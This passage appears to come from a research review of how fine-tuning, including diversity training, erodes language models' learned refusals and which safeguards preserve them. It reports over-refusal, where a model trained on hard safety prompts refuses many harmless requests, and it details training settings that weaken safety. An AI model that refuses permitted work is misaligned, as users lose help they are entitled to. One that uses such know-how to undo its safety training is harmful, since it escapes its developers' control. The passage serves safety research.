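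Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over 20 possibilities. If it always refuses with the same sentence, $C^+$ is 1 and the rebound force is $-0.9+0.005$, or about −0.9. If it uses ten sentences equally often, $C^+$ is 0.1 and the force is about −0.09, so the pull away from safety is about ten times weaker. Training data unrelated to safety contribute almost nothing to the driving force, so that force would barely offset the pull in either case.

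The researchers first gave pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B a short warm-up on Alpaca. They then taught each model to refuse using one of the four sets of safe replies mentioned earlier, which ranged from one fixed sentence, through ten fixed sentences and ordinary replies by Qwen3-8B, to replies in ten styles. Finally, they trained the models on either unsafe answers or harmless Alpaca data and tracked the share of safe answers, sampling at temperature 1.

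Models that learned from more varied replies reached a higher level of safety in the first stage. In the second stage, they lost it more slowly than models that started at the same level of safety but had learned from less varied replies. The models ranked in the same order when the second stage used only Alpaca. More varied refusals therefore also seem to last longer, which is encouraging for a developer who wants both variety and safety.

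Differences other than variety could also contribute. Qwen3-8B's replies address the particular request and the fixed sentences don't, so the sets differ in content and probably in length. The training and test requests also came from the same collection, so the experiment tests how long learned refusals last, not how well they extend to new requests. The researchers didn't measure the two forces directly, and they present the results as consistent with the theory.

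In further experiments, unsafe training quickly returned the models to their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted. Yet some effect of that training remained in the weights. When the researchers trained the models to refuse again, those that had originally received more safety training learned faster, although all started this stage at the same measured level of safety. In one run, after unsafe training had reversed the behavioural effect of 1,024 steps of safety training, Gemma-2-2B still gave the safe answers about 40% more probability per token than the original model did.

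Models that had learned to misbehave broadly and then returned to normal could relapse after a few steps of bad training. Two models can therefore behave equally well on a safety test and still differ in how quickly later training would make them unsafe.

### Safeguards during fine-tuning

Adding examples of refusal to the training data is the simplest safeguard, but more examples don't always work better. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Even with safety examples, the rate was still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

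The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that randomly chosen safety examples helped some combinations of model and task, did little for others and occasionally made things worse. Examples helped more when they used requests the model still answered than when they used requests it already refused. The paper's method compares the model's internal state for its own reply to a harmful request with its state for a safe reply, and selects the examples where the two differ most. With added safety examples amounting to 1% of the data, an average of 59.23% of harmful requests succeeded against Llama3-8B-Instruct across seven tasks when the examples were random, and 13.70% when they were selected by this method.

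Difficult safety examples can also teach a model to refuse too much. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on training models with their own hardest prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful requests refused 74% to 84% of harmless requests worded like disguised harmful ones. It also refused about a third of plain harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless requests with suspicious wording to the training data lowered the first rate to between 30% and 51% and the second to about 15%. It also raised the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded from 2–3% to 5–8%, still well below the original model's rate.

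Smaller training steps also protect refusals. Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches generally weakened refusals more. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm rose as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, then levelled off, and suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution. But a high rate often works better for the task. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, all three of their models became much less safe on most tasks but usually more accurate, so a developer who looks only at task accuracy would usually choose the more dangerous setting.

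In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, LoRA and ASAM, a training method that looks for solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights, limited the early collapse. Their protection weakened as the amount of training data grew. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes a system that estimates during training how unsafe the model is becoming and restricts the weight updates when the estimate is high. The estimate comes from either a judge model or the model's internal state before it answers. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this preserved refusals through both harmless and harmful fine-tuning while performance on the new task stayed competitive.

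A third kind of safeguard protects the opening of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) reports that a model becomes less safe the more fine-tuning changes the probabilities of its first few tokens. The method puts the beginning of each training answer into the prompt, so that training does less to change how the model starts its own answers.

Post-training narrows a model's choices most at the first few tokens. In diversity training, using this last safeguard to hold those tokens in place for every prompt would therefore also preserve much of the sameness that the developer wants to remove. The developer could instead penalise changes to the opening only on harmful requests, leaving the openings of stories and jokes free to vary. This would require a set of harmful requests broad enough to cover those the model will receive in use.

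### How much of this applies to diversity training

The evidence applies most directly to methods that fine-tune an aligned model on other writers' answers without constraining it to stay close to the original model. PRISM does this with stories, and it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on unusually varied data. DivPO and similar methods select among the model's own answers, as the control by Fraser and colleagues roughly did, so they probably carry less risk from unfamiliar text. But DivPO deliberately favours answers that the model rarely gives, whereas the control kept the model's answers in roughly their original proportions.

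Leakage may be a greater concern for diversity training than for ordinary fine-tuning, because diversity training is meant to spread probability over more answers. In theory, TOFU has the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning followed by sampling at a temperature of 1.25. If that flattening spread to harmful requests, a refusal's logit lead of 4 over compliance would shrink to 3.2, and the chance of compliance at temperature 1 would rise from 1.8% to 3.9%. Tests that use greedy decoding would miss this increase, because refusal would still be the more likely response.

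*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, and supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 3.0% in the Instruct line and 8.9% in the Think line. DPO then raised the rate in both lines. Karouzos and colleagues had found that DPO also made both lines' answers less varied.

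The RL-Zero model trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, yet its unsafe rate was only 10.3%. Another RL-Zero model, trained on general tasks, reached 55.7%, well above the base model's rate. These stages differ in their data as well as their methods, and a weak model may score as safe because its answers are useless. Even so, the results don't support the idea that more varied answers alone make a model less safe. They also suggest that preference training should have its own safety test, whether or not it aims for variety.
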